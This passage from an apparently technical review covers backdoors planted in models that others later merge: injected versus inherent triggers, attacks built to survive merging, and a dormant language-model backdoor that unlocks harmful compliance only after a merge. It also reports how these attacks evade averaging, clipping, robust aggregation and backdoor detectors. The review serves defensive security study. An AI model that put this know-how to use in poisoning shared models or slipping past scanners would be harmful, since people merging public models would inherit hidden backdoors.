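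Both findings come from comparing the merge with individual clean models, which are much more accurate. A fairer comparison would be with a merge in which the model contributed for the task being tested was clean. Yang and colleagues don't report a merge of six clean models, but they report other merges, with backdoors in different models, that can serve as partial controls. In the table below, the third column comes from a merge in which only the DTD model had a backdoor, except in the DTD row, which uses the merge with backdoored RESISC45 and EuroSAT models. The last column comes from three merges with two backdoored models each. All figures are ASRs in percent under plain averaging.

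| Task | Clean model alone | Merge, task's own model clean | Merge, task's own model backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | 42.1 | 18.3 | 86.2 |
| EuroSAT | 24.4 | 83.6 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 36.2 | 72.0 | 92.9 |
| MNIST | 20.8 | 36.8 | 68.5 |
| Cars | 2.4 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| DTD | 22.8 | 26.1 | 73.6 |

Merged models did inherit backdoors from the individual task models, which is called succession. On every task, the ASR was higher when the task's own model had a backdoor, by 39 points on average. For RESISC45 the difference was 68 points, so most of that backdoor's effect remained even though averaging diluted it sixfold. EuroSAT's ASR of 100% overstates its backdoor's effect, because the merged model gave the attacker's answer 83.6% of the time even when the EuroSAT model was clean. For the two attacked tasks in the main experiment, the appropriate baseline is therefore about 51% rather than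 33%, and the backdoors account for about 42 points of the ASR after merging.

### How much of the transfer is lost accuracy?

SVHN had an ASR of 72.0% when the only backdoor in the merge was in the texture model, and 73.2% when there were backdoors in both satellite models. These are very different attacks, so the near-identical results suggest a common cause that has little to do with either. One candidate is accuracy, which fell on SVHN from 96.3% to 66.0% in the main experiment. The same six models gave very different results when other methods merged them:

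| How the SVHN task was served | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SVHN model alone | 96.3 | 36.2 |
| Plain averaging | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| AdaMerging, one coefficient per model | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Fisher merging | 78.4 | 62.2 |
| TIES | 85.1 | 49.6 |
| AdaMerging, one coefficient per layer | 92.5 | 38.2 |
| RegMean | 92.9 | 42.7 |

Merged models that were more accurate on SVHN had a lower ASR there, with only small exceptions. Layer-wise AdaMerging restored nearly all of the accuracy and brought the ASR to within two points of the clean model's. The backdoors still worked on the two attacked tasks, where the ASR was 73.2%. Most of the apparent transfer to SVHN therefore seems to come from the accuracy the model lost in merging.

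However, ordinary mistakes can't fully explain the ASR of 73%, because the averaged model misclassified only 34% of house numbers without a trigger. The trigger itself must also have caused errors. In terms of the toy example, averaging had reduced the true class's lead, so a push that was too weak to change the clean SVHN model's prediction for most images was now enough.

That push probably didn't come from the satellite models. The clean SVHN model's ASR is 36.2% whichever other models have backdoors, so the team appears to have tested each task with its own trigger. If so, the experiment did not test whether the trigger for satellite images also works on house numbers, though a reader might take "transfer" to mean that.

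Still, there is some evidence of genuine transfer between similar tasks, such as SVHN and MNIST, which both consist of digits. When the MNIST and Cars models had backdoors, SVHN's ASR under plain averaging was 89.4%, about 17 points higher than when only the texture model had one. MNIST's ASR rose from 36.8% to 60.9% when the SVHN model also had a backdoor. Accuracy on the affected task was almost the same in each pair of merges, so it can't explain these differences. A backdoor that steers one set of digits towards a class may well have a similar effect on another set.

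Zhu and colleagues tested for spillover more directly. They used a backdoor designed for merging (described in the next section), whose target was a class of car, and counted how often its trigger changed predictions on five other tasks. It changed 55.6% of predictions in the individual models and 69.6% in the merged one. For traffic signs, merging lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 43.1% and raised the share of changed predictions from 49.5% to 91.6%, which again looks like the effect of a weakened classifier. But for pets, the share rose from 42.6% to 58.9% even though accuracy fell by less than three points. So lost accuracy explains some of the spillover, but probably not all of it.

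Their measure counts any change of prediction, including a change from one wrong answer to another, so it overstates what an attacker gains and is a better measure of how disruptive the trigger is. The trigger changed between 31% and 56% of predictions even in the clean individual models for the four tasks that the attacker had nothing to do with, so its effect doesn't come from the backdoor alone.

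### Injected and inherent triggers

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) distinguishes between injected and inherent triggers. An injected trigger is an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, that has an effect only because someone trained a model to respond to it. An inherent trigger is a pattern that the attacker has optimised to mislead the base model without any backdoor training. Attackers can optimise against the base model because merging requires the models to share one, and it is usually public.

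Merging multiplies each task vector by a coefficient but includes the base weights in full. It therefore shrinks the response to an injected trigger, which exists only in the attacker's task vector, but not a weakness that was already in the base.

To compare injected and inherent triggers, Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored CLIP model with clean ones. They used BadNets for the injected trigger and BadMerging, which Zhang and colleagues designed for merging, for the inherent one. BadMerging also trains the attacker's model to respond to its trigger, so it combines an inherent trigger with an injected response. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

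| Merge containing one backdoored model | CIFAR100, injected | CIFAR100, inherent | ImageNet100, injected | ImageNet100, inherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, same task, λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 27.3 | 0.3 | 84.0 |
| Six models, same task, λ = 0.2 | 0.3 | 34.9 | 0.4 | 97.0 |
| Six models, different tasks, λ = 0.2 | 2.0 | 99.9 | 0.7 | 99.9 |

The injected trigger is practically useless in all three merges. The inherent trigger survives in all three, but on CIFAR100 it is much weaker when the other models do the same task. Same-task models recognise the same images, and their task vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Each model therefore adds to the true class's lead. Task vectors for different tasks are almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.042 in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues,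 so models for cars and pets do little to protect the classification of everyday objects.

Pawlak and colleagues ran an even clearer test by merging only clean models and applying both kinds of trigger. The injected trigger had no effect, as expected, but the inherent one still worked. Adding more models for the same task to the merge weakened its effect, but adding more models for other tasks did not.

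Zhang and colleagues report a similar case, in which the attacker optimises the trigger but does no backdoor training. On CIFAR100, this trigger fooled the fine-tuned model only 0.5% of the time. After that model was merged with five models for other tasks, the trigger succeeded 18.2% of the time under task arithmetic, 42.2% under RegMean and 52.3% under TIES. Fine-tuning had largely removed the base model's vulnerability on this task, but merging brought part of it back. The team notes that TIES and RegMean produce models closer to the base model, on which the trigger works best.

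Defenders are usually advised to use a smaller merging coefficient because it removes more of an injected backdoor. The advice reverses for an inherent trigger, which becomes more effective as a smaller coefficient moves the merged model back towards the base. Clean models trained on the same task can make up for this because each contributes its own version of the repair, but in a merge of different tasks no other model has one.

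Arora and colleagues therefore studied a favourable case for merging. The models they merged did the same task, and their attackers didn't optimise triggers against the base model. BITE was the closest they came to testing an inherent trigger, and most of its remaining success after merging was due to the baseline rate in clean models, which merging clean models can't remove.

The distinction does not fully predict which backdoors survive merging. The toy example implies that an injected trigger can survive too if its push is large enough, and Pawlak and colleagues built a strengthened version of BadNets that worked every time in a merge of six. Their account also assumes that the effects of task vectors add linearly, and they tested it only on CLIP-type image classifiers.

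### Does this explain TrojViT?

TrojViT (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) has features of both kinds of trigger. In the original attack, the attacker starts with a clean model and finds the parts of the image that most affect the model's output. The attacker then optimises a pattern for those parts, so that it draws the model's attention and raises the target class's score. The attacker changes the model's weights only after optimising the pattern. In one model with 22 million parameters, changing 213 of them was enough.

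The pattern is already effective before the weights are changed. On ImageNet, it caused an unmodified DeiT-small to assign 31.2% of images to the target class, while the triggers of five other attacks did so for less than 0.1%. In four other vision transformers, the pattern's success rate was between 6.1% and 39.0%. Changing the weights then raised the attack success rate to about 99% or more in all five models.

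Yang and colleagues' results also indicate that the trigger works without a backdoor. Their clean model was 95.3% accurate on RESISC45, which has 45 classes, so it should have put only a few percent of images in any one class by mistake. With the trigger added, it put 42.1% of images in the attacker's class.

A trigger of this kind could survive dilution even if neither of its parts would be enough alone. In the toy example, the pattern itself might add 3 points to the target class in any model, and the backdoor a further 10 in the attacker's model. Merging six models would leave 1.7 of the backdoor's points, far short of the 4 needed. The pattern's 3 points would bring the total to 4.7, and the attack would succeed. This would fit the results on RESISC45, where the merged model gave the attacker's answer 18.3% of the time with a clean contributor and 86.2% with a backdoored one. On EuroSAT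 and SVHN, the pattern alone seems to have been nearly enough.

A competing explanation is that the attack changed the models enough for the backdoor to survive dilution, whether or not the trigger was inherent. Accuracy in the backdoored models fell from 78.1% to 64.0% on Cars and from 78.7% to 61.5% on DTD, which suggests that the attack changed them a good deal. The results for Cars favour this explanation, because the pattern misled the clean model on only 2.4% of images and a merge with a clean Cars model on 1.3%, yet the ASR was 50.5% when the Cars model in the merge had a backdoor.

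Nobody seems to have tested which explanation is right. Pawlak and colleagues compared only BadNets and BadMerging, and Zhu and colleagues tested BadMerging and a variant of it for models fine-tuned with LoRA. TrojViT also differs from their inherent triggers in that its attacker optimises the pattern against the model that will carry the backdoor, which in a merge is a fine-tuned model and not the base. This could matter because a pattern that misleads one fine-tuned model might not mislead the base or the other contributors. Applying the TrojViT triggers to the base model and to a merge of six clean models would show how much of their effect is inherent.

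## Does averaging still work when the attacker expects it?

Averaging mostly doesn't work against an adaptive attacker, who expects the defence and designs the backdoor to withstand it. Such an attacker can keep a backdoor working on about 90% or more of triggered images in merges of six or eight models for different tasks. Averaging works better when the other models do the same task as the malicious one. It also removed a language-model backdoor designed with merging in mind, but only in larger merges.

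### Two ways to defeat dilution

Dilution works only if the backdoor needs a large merging coefficient λ. In the toy example from the previous section, the true class leads by 4 points and an ordinary trigger adds 10 points in the attacker's own model, so it adds 10λ points in a merge. An attacker can make the backdoor much stronger than it needs to be, or make it depend less on λ.

| Coefficient λ | Ordinary backdoor | Amplified backdoor | Backdoor that works at every λ |
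|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The attack succeeds wherever the number exceeds 4. Averaging can still defeat the amplified backdoor, but the defender needs 13 models instead of three. Dilution does not stop the backdoor in the last column, because its trigger works even at λ = 0, where the attacker's model contributes nothing to the merge.

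An inherent trigger exploits a weakness in the base model, so it can work even at λ = 0, when the attacker's model contributes nothing to the merge. Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging around this idea. If triggered images are classified as the target class at both λ = 0 and λ = 1, they probably will be at the values in between, because their features change gradually as λ increases.

They first added the trigger to CIFAR100 images and tested merges of five clean models for other tasks. The merged models assigned 96% to 98% of these images to the attacker's class, depending on the merging algorithm. Adding a clean CIFAR100 model to the merge lowered the attack success rate (ASR) under task arithmetic to 18.2%. With the attacker's CIFAR100 model instead, the ASR was 98.1%.

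### One malicious model among six or eight

BadMerging has an on-task version, which attacks the task the attacker's model was trained for, and an off-task version, which attacks a task that another contributor's model brings to the merge. For example, an off-task attacker could contribute a model for everyday photographs and make the merged model classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. The attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it, but not the other contributor's model or data.

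The table gives the ASR in percent for merges of one malicious model and five clean ones. In the last column, the attacker contributed a CIFAR100 model, and the target was a make of car.

| Merging algorithm | CIFAR100, on-task | ImageNet100, on-task | Cars, off-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 98.1 | 99.98 | 96.3 |
| TIES | 99.3 | 99.8 | 90.3 |
| RegMean | 96.7 | 99.8 | 89.2 |
| AdaMerging | 99.5 | 99.98 | 95.0 |
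| Surgery | 99.2 | 99.96 | 90.8 |

Surgery adds a small correction module to a model merged with AdaMerging. These algorithms have quite different effects on ordinary backdoors, but none offers much protection here. Cars was also one of the harder targets. The off-task ASR was between 93% and 99% when the target was a stop sign, and about 99% or more when it was a type of satellite image.

Adding tasks weakened the attack a little. Under task arithmetic, the on-task ASR was 100% with two tasks, 99.9% with four, 98.1% with six and 92.5% with eight. The coefficient stayed at 0.3, so the decline must come from interference by the other models rather than extra dilution. The experiment didn't include plain averaging of eight models, which would have reduced the coefficient to 0.125. But Pawlak and colleagues obtained an ASR of 99.9% with six tasks and a coefficient of 0.2, close to the 0.167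 that averaging would give.

The attack can't be detected from the merged model's accuracy, which averaged 76.4% over the six tasks with the malicious model and 76.5% with a clean one in its place. Keeping the merge secret doesn't help much either. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker see the other contributors' updates in advance, the on-task ASR rose only from 98.1% to 100%.

### Merges of models for the same task

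BadMerging does much worse when all the models have learned the attacked task, because each of the other models then helps repair the base model's weakness. In Pawlak and colleagues' ten-model merges from earlier, with λ = 0.1, BadMerging's attack success rate was 27% on CIFAR100 and 84% on ImageNet100.

The strength of that repair may also explain why the two datasets differ so much. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a trigger fooled a model fine-tuned on ImageNet100 without any backdoor training on 5.8% of images, compared with 0.5% for CIFAR100. Fine-tuning on ImageNet100 apparently repairs less of the weakness, so averaging with nine clean models gives less protection.

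The evidence conflicts, though. Zhang and colleagues also averaged models for the same task and report that BadMerging's ASR stayed above 90% throughout. The choice of target class probably can't explain the gap, since Pawlak and colleagues' CIFAR100 results varied by about 12 points around their mean across five targets, all of them aquatic mammals. A more likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' attacker prepares differently for same-task merges, while Pawlak and colleagues describe a trigger optimised against the base model, which is the preparation for a merge of different tasks. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, 27% is the result for an attacker who expected merging but guessed the wrong kind, and a defender should plan for an ASR above 90%.

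Pawlak and colleagues then built a stronger attack, the sparse backdoor vector. A backdoor vector is the difference between a backdoored model and a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. They combined several of these vectors into one malicious model, which preserves what the vectors have in common. The table shows the ASR in percent after merging this model with nine clean models for the same task, again at λ = 0.1.

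| Image encoder and attack | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| **CLIP ViT-B/32** | | |
| BadMerging | 27.3 | 84.0 |
| Sparse backdoor vector, inherent trigger | 97.2 | 99.99 |
| Sparse backdoor vector, injected trigger | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| **CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger)** | | |
| BadMerging | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sparse backdoor vector, inherent trigger | 32.2 | 94.1 |
| Sparse backdoor vector, injected trigger | 17.1 | 81.9 |
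| **ConvNeXt (a convolutional network)** | | |
| BadMerging | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Sparse backdoor vector, inherent trigger | 100 | 99.99 |
| Sparse backdoor vector, injected trigger | 100 | 99.5 |

On the standard encoder, ViT-B/32, the new attack closes most of the gap that same-task partners had opened. Averaging the backdoor vectors gave 27.6% and 84.8%, almost no improvement, so the gain comes from how the team combined them. Clean accuracy was within a tenth of a point of that of a merge with no malicious model.

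The injected trigger, which has no support from the base model, behaves like the amplified backdoor in the toy example. On ViT-B/32, the strengthened version worked every time in a merge of six models, but on only 12% and 29% of images in the merge of ten. Merging enough models can therefore still defeat a strengthened backdoor. On ConvNeXt, merging ten models didn't defeat it, even though ordinary BadMerging hardly worked there. The distinction between injected and inherent triggers is a poor guide to the outcome on that network.

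BadMerging did no better than chance on the larger CLIP encoder. Pawlak and colleagues suspect it failed because the trigger didn't fit inside a single one of the small patches into which this encoder divides an image. But when Zhang and colleagues merged models for different tasks, using the same encoder and a trigger that also covered 1% of the image, they measured on-task ASRs of 94.5% to nearly 100%. The trigger's size therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it probably also matters that Pawlak and colleagues merged models trained for the same task.

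### Attackers with little computing power

Both attacks so far assume that the attacker can fine-tune all of a model's weights, which takes a lot of compute for large models. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limited the attacker to LoRA, which takes less. This weakened BadMerging considerably. With one malicious model among six on the larger CLIP encoder, its on-task ASR under task arithmetic fell from 98.6% to 57.3%.

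The likely reason is that LoRA had moved the malicious model only about 4% as far from the base as full fine-tuning, while the other contributors had fine-tuned all their weights. LoBAM compensates by amplifying the part of the attacker's update that carries the backdoor. It builds on BadMerging, so it combines both responses to dilution from the toy example.

Yin and colleagues tested plain averaging on three groups of six tasks, with each model at a coefficient of one sixth. The table gives the on-task ASR in percent.

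| Merging algorithm and attack | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, BadMerging with LoRA | 53.8 | 57.6 | 51.8 |
| Plain averaging, LoBAM | 98.7 | 99.3 | 96.4 |
| AdaMerging, BadMerging with LoRA | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| AdaMerging, LoBAM | 74.5 | 85.9 | 73.7 |

AdaMerging was the only algorithm that visibly weakened LoBAM. That protection disappeared on two smaller CLIP encoders, where the ASR was at least 97.6%. It also disappeared when the honest contributors used LoRA too, and every algorithm then left the ASR above 98%. Small honest updates presumably do less to counteract an amplified malicious one. The LoRA result matters for real merges because many people fine-tune large models that way.

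The number of models made little difference. Under task arithmetic, LoBAM's on-task ASR was at least 99% with two models and between 94% and 96% with eight.

### Language models that write text

A text generator seems harder to attack in this way. An image classifier makes one choice, while a language model produces a long series of words, each depending on those before it. A small disturbance from the merge can change an early word and, through it, the rest of the answer. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why earlier attacks on merging, including LoBAM, perform poorly when adapted to text.

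A later attack prepares the malicious model for many possible merges instead of a single one. The attacker controls only that model and doesn't know the other models, the merging algorithm or the coefficients. In tests across six merging algorithms and more than 170 merged models, the main reported result was a rise in backdoor success from 20% with earlier attacks to 100%. The attack also raised the success rate of jailbreaks, which get a merged model to answer harmful requests despite its safety training, from 20% to 80%. Jailbreaking needs no secret trigger, so anyone who uses the merged model could exploit this weakness.

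*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence that averaging can fail when the attacker expects it. It describes a backdoor that is dormant in the attacker's own model and becomes active only through merging. On its own, the malicious model refused every harmful request in the test, with or without the trigger. After it was merged with one or two clean models, the merged model complied with 86% to 96% of triggered requests, across three language models and three merging algorithms. These figures count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were actually harmful, the range was 72% to 86%.

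Plain averaging defeated this attack once enough models were merged. The ASR was 91.67% with two models, then fell to 87.5%, 16.67%, 4.17% and finally zero as more were added. The steep drop from 87.5% to 16.67% resembles the sudden collapse of model fingerprints at low coefficients.

When Chen and colleagues used task arithmetic with a fixed coefficient of λ = 1, so that the malicious update always entered in full, the ASR stayed between 93% and 96% in merges of two to seven models. Averaging therefore removed the backdoor by shrinking the coefficient, and not just by including other models. However, the seven-model merge at λ = 1 complied with 92.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger. Adding so many full updates had destroyed its safety training, so the attacker no longer needed a backdoor.

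The averaging result comes from an attack that Chen and colleagues had not optimised against averaging. They showed that the attack also works at λ = 0.4, but averaging many models gives each model a much smaller coefficient. An attacker who prepares for small coefficients might do better, as attackers on image models have done, and the RogueMerge results make this more plausible for text. Even against the unoptimised attack, a person who averaged two language models to combine their skills would have got almost no protection.

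Still, a backdoor designed to survive merging doesn't always survive it. Chen and colleagues also adapted Merge Hijacking, an earlier attack built to withstand merging, to make models comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the adapted attack's ASR under task arithmetic was 93.3% with one clean partner and 6.7% with two. Under TIES, which also preserved fingerprints that another algorithm removed, it stayed at about 92% in both cases.

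### Which assumptions hold on public model hubs?

The disagreement between the favourable results of Arora and colleagues and the later attacks comes largely from what each side is allowed to do.

| Study | What the attacker has | What the defender has |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Ordinary backdoors, mostly from poisoned data; no preparation for merging | A suspect model and a choice of partners for the same task |
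| BadMerging | One model, full fine-tuning, data for one task | Control of the merge; a small set of unlabelled test images |
| LoBAM | One model, LoRA only, data for one task | Control of the merge |
| Sparse backdoor vectors | One model in the merge, but several trained to prepare it | Control of the merge; no training data and no knowledge of whether any model is malicious |
| RogueMerge | One model and a small set of attack examples | Full access to the weights of every contributed model and of the merged one |
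| Merge-activated backdoor | One model and full control of its fine-tuning | A platform that scans each model before release |

In the five attack papers, the attacker knows the base model but not the other models being merged, the merging algorithm or the coefficients. This is realistic for a public hub, where a person who uploads a model can't know what others will do with it. But the BadMerging results suggest that not knowing these details hinders the attacker very little.

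The weaker assumption is that somebody will choose the malicious model. All the experiments start with that model already in the merge, so they measure its effect after it is chosen, not how likely people are to choose it. Merging is common enough to give an attacker opportunities. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged descendants of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Hugging Face. People often choose which models to merge by their test scores, and an attacker can make a malicious model score well.

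An attacker could get people to merge a mediocre malicious model by advertising it as a safety specialist. The model carrying the merge-activated backdoor scored 60.1% on a programming test, against 69.4% for the base model, but it refused every harmful request on a safety benchmark. Adding it to a merge of a programming model and a multilingual model raised the safety score from 73.8% to 83.3% and lowered the programming score from 78.3% to 71.6%. Someone who merged models to improve safety, and tested the result without the trigger, would have seen the improvement they wanted.

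In Arora and colleagues' study, the defender can choose several models for the same task to merge, which is less typical on a model hub. People who combine a programming model with a multilingual one usually have no second model for each skill, and BadMerging works best in that setting.

RogueMerge assumes that the defender has full access to the weights, which is realistic because anyone who merges models must have the files. The next section covers whether inspecting them reveals anything. Amplified backdoors require larger changes to the weights, but they aren't necessarily easy to spot, because a LoRA update starts out so small that LoBAM's amplified models can end up no further from the base model than benign ones.

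In the attack papers, the attacker can add only one malicious model per merge, which underestimates the threat. On a public hub, the same person can upload several models under different names, and each one included in the merge restores part of the backdoor effect that averaging had removed.

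## Can a defender recognise a malicious model before merging it?

A defender who could tell which contributed model is malicious would leave it out of the merge. Nobody has yet shown a reliable way to identify such a model when the attacker expects a merge. Comparing the contributed updates works poorly if the models do different tasks, and well-known backdoor detectors missed the attacks from the previous section. Two detectors from 2026 do much better, but only on ordinary backdoors.

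### Outlier rules from federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of one model on their private data and send their updates to a server, which averages them. A single malicious client can ruin a plain average, so from about 2017 researchers proposed rules for limiting or discarding unusual updates. A person who merges models is in much the same position as the server, but combines task vectors instead of client updates.

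In norm clipping, the server scales any update longer than a set limit down to that limit. An update's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean deletes a fixed number of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) uses the trimmed mean.

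Krum selects an update by its distance from the others. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) defines it for a server that receives n updates, of which at most f are malicious. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and keeps only the update with the lowest score. A variant called multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

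Suppose four honest clients send the updates (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), whose mean is (1.75, 2). A fifth, malicious client sends (6, −8).

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Averages all five updates | (2.6, 0) |
| Norm clipping, limit 4 | Shrinks the malicious update from length 10 to 4, giving (2.4, −3.2), then averages | (1.88, 0.96) |
| Median | Takes the middle of 1, 2, 2, 2, 6 and of −8, 1, 2, 2, 3 | (2, 2) |
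| Trimmed mean | Deletes one value at each end, then averages 2, 2, 2 and 1, 2, 2 | (2, 1.67) |
| Krum, f = 1 | Keeps (2, 2), whose total is 2; the other honest updates have 3 and the malicious one 213 | (2, 2) |

The plain mean loses the second parameter's change entirely, while the median and Krum come close to the honest mean. Such rules can work against backdoors in federated training. In experiments from *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), the median and the trimmed mean kept the success rates of two backdoor attacks at 6% or less. They were weaker against attacks meant to ruin the whole model, one of which raised the error rate under the median from 7% to 58%.

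### Why honest task vectors don't resemble each other

All four honest updates in the example point in roughly the same direction, because federated clients usually train on one shared task. But the task vectors of models trained for different tasks are almost at right angles to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.042.

Suppose five honest models each learn a different skill by changing a different parameter by 3. For each of these parameters, four of the five changes are zero. The median is therefore zero, and so is the trimmed mean, because it deletes the 3 as an extreme value. Both rules return the base model without any of the five skills. The five updates are equally far apart, so Krum picks one arbitrarily and discards the other four skills. Real task vectors overlap more than this, but the same problem arises. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes it for groups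 of cooperating AI agents, where an honest specialist can be an outlier because it has information that the others lack.

The number of models in a merge is a further obstacle. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 models when f of them are malicious, so a defender needs at least five to guard against one attacker. Zhang and colleagues' RogueMerge paper describes merges of three to five tasks as common practice.

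Merges of models for the same task should be easier to screen, since their task vectors point in similar directions. The similarity was about 0.55 in the ten-model experiments described earlier. But a backdoor can still be hard to spot, because clean models also differ a lot from each other. Two task vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.55 are 0.95 of that length apart, so clean models are almost as far from each other as from the base. If an attacker takes an ordinary model for the task and adds a backdoor vector 0.3 times as long as its task vector, at right angles to all the task vectors, the model's distance from the clean ones grows by only about 5%.

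The median and the trimmed mean might still help here, because they limit the effect of extreme values without having to identify the attacker. Nobody seems to have tested either rule, or Krum, on merged models. Zhang and colleagues attacked same-task merges with BadMerging but ran their detectors only on merges of different tasks.

### Norm clipping on merged language models

Norm clipping doesn't depend on honest updates being similar. RogueMerge applied it to merges of language models in which one model was malicious. The table shows the attack's success rate at different clipping limits, for a backdoor and for an attack that makes the merged model easier to jailbreak. Utility is the merged model's average score on its tasks as a percentage of the base model's score.

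| Clipping limit | Backdoor ASR | Utility | Jailbreak success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 132 | 69.8 | 128 |
| 1.5 | 80.0 | 130 | 46.5 | 117 |
| 1.0 | 40.5 | 123 | 40.3 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 112 | 29.5 | 114 |

Zhang and colleagues' results for the backdoor are more encouraging than their conclusion that the loss of utility is prohibitive. They compare the clipped merges with the unclipped malicious merge, which scored 132, but a merge with no malicious model scored 123. Compared with that clean merge, a limit of 1.0 loses no utility, and the backdoor fails more often than it works. A limit of 0.5 eliminates the backdoor but lowers utility by 11 points, which some defenders would accept.

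Clipping a task vector has the same effect as giving it a smaller merging coefficient, so it is a form of dilution applied to the longest updates. The attackers had not prepared for clipping and, as with other forms of dilution, one who expected it could try to train a backdoor that works within the limit.

### Can the length or direction of an update give the attacker away?

The same team tried to identify the malicious model by the direction of its task vector. They calculated each task vector's average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) to the others. The jailbreaking version of their model had a distance of 0.9634, within the benign models' range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. They also measured how well malicious and benign vectors separate into two groups, and got a silhouette score of 0.0215. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean the groups overlap.

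These numbers are weak evidence of whether the malicious model has a recognisable signature, because when all the vectors are nearly at right angles, almost any way of dividing them into two groups gives a silhouette score near zero. However, the test shows that comparing whole task vectors does not work in this setting.

A task vector's length is no more reliable for detecting a backdoor. *BADTV* (2025) describes an attack whose task vector carries two backdoors, one for users who add the vector to a model and one for users who subtract it. For a traffic-sign task, the clean task vector had length 328.95, and two poisoned ones had lengths 327.25 and 328.96. Tests based on cosine similarity and on the internal structure of the weight matrices did not reliably detect the backdoor either.

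Measuring a model's distance from the base may not expose LoBAM's backdoors, even though amplification increases that distance, because the malicious models can end up no further away than benign ones. Benign models trained in full were 61.8 from the base, while a malicious model amplified sixfold was only 57.0 away. The attack already reached full strength at an amplification of about 3.5 to 4.5.

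That camouflage depends on what models the other contributors submit. Before amplification, a malicious LoRA model was at a distance of only about 5 from the base model, and honest LoRA models would presumably be at a similar distance. An amplified model would then be several times further from the base than the honest ones. Yin and colleagues don't report a distance test for that case. A defender merging LoRA models should run one, since it takes very little compute.

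Yin and colleagues instead compared 60 benign and 20 malicious models with t-SNE, a method that compresses long lists of numbers into a few dimensions for plotting. The two kinds of model were mixed together in the plots for each layer. This is weak evidence that they can't be told apart, because the comparison has no numerical score and compressing millions of weights to three dimensions can easily hide a difference that a trained classifier would find.

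### What backdoor detectors found

Other detectors examine how a model behaves. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. A backdoored class should need an unusually small pattern, because the trigger is a shortcut. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index from the pattern sizes and flags a model if the index is above 2.

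MM-BD estimates the largest margin by which each class's score can exceed the scores of all other classes. Backdoor training tends to make this margin unusually large for the target class. MM-BD computes a p-value from these margins and flags the model if it is below 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues ran both on BadMerging, before and after the merge:

| Attacker's task and model | Neural Cleanse, before merging | Neural Cleanse, merged | MM-BD, before merging | MM-BD, merged |
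|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, clean | 1.16 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR100, on-task backdoor | 1.01 | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR100, off-task backdoor | 1.51 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet100, clean | 0.89 | 1.48 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet100, on-task backdoor | 1.57 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet100, off-task backdoor | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Neither detector flagged anything. Moving the thresholds wouldn't have helped much, because some backdoored models looked less suspicious than the clean ones. Neural Cleanse also missed LoBAM, scoring merged models between 0.83 and 1.57.

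Scale-Up works at a later stage, filtering individual inputs while the merged model is in use. It alters each image and checks how much the prediction changes, because predictions for triggered images tend to be unusually stable. With a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, it missed 43.5% of BadMerging's triggered images on average. The team counts this as a failure, and it is a poor result for a security filter, though the filter still caught more than half of the triggered images.

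The attacks' designers ran all of these tests, and they had an interest in seeing the detectors fail. The BadMerging results also lack a positive control, such as an ordinary BadNets backdoor in the same kind of model. Without one, it's hard to say whether BadMerging is unusually stealthy or the detectors just don't work on CLIP. The BADTV results suggest the second explanation, since six detectors failed, including Neural Cleanse and MM-BD. BADTV attributes this partly to the fact that CLIP classifies images by comparing them with class names, unlike the classifiers for which many detectors were designed.

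RogueMerge tested two scanners on language models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output from the model's word probabilities, gave the true target a score of 0.38, below the detection threshold of 0.85. The second scanner tried to recover the trigger, but its 20 best guesses did not include it.

An attack that needs no trigger is easier to find, because a defender can send harmful requests to the malicious model and measure the same weakness an attacker would exploit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they then made the attack depend on a trigger word. Without that word, the malicious model's jailbreak rate was within about two points of a clean model's, so the test no longer detected the attack.

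### Cleaning a suspect without identifying it

A defender who can't tell which model is malicious could try to clean every model before merging. This takes data and computing power, which merging is supposed to save, and it hasn't worked well. Fine-tuning the RogueMerge model on clean instructions only lowered its backdoor's success rate after merging from 99.3% to 98.3%. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's answers, lowered it to 59.8%.

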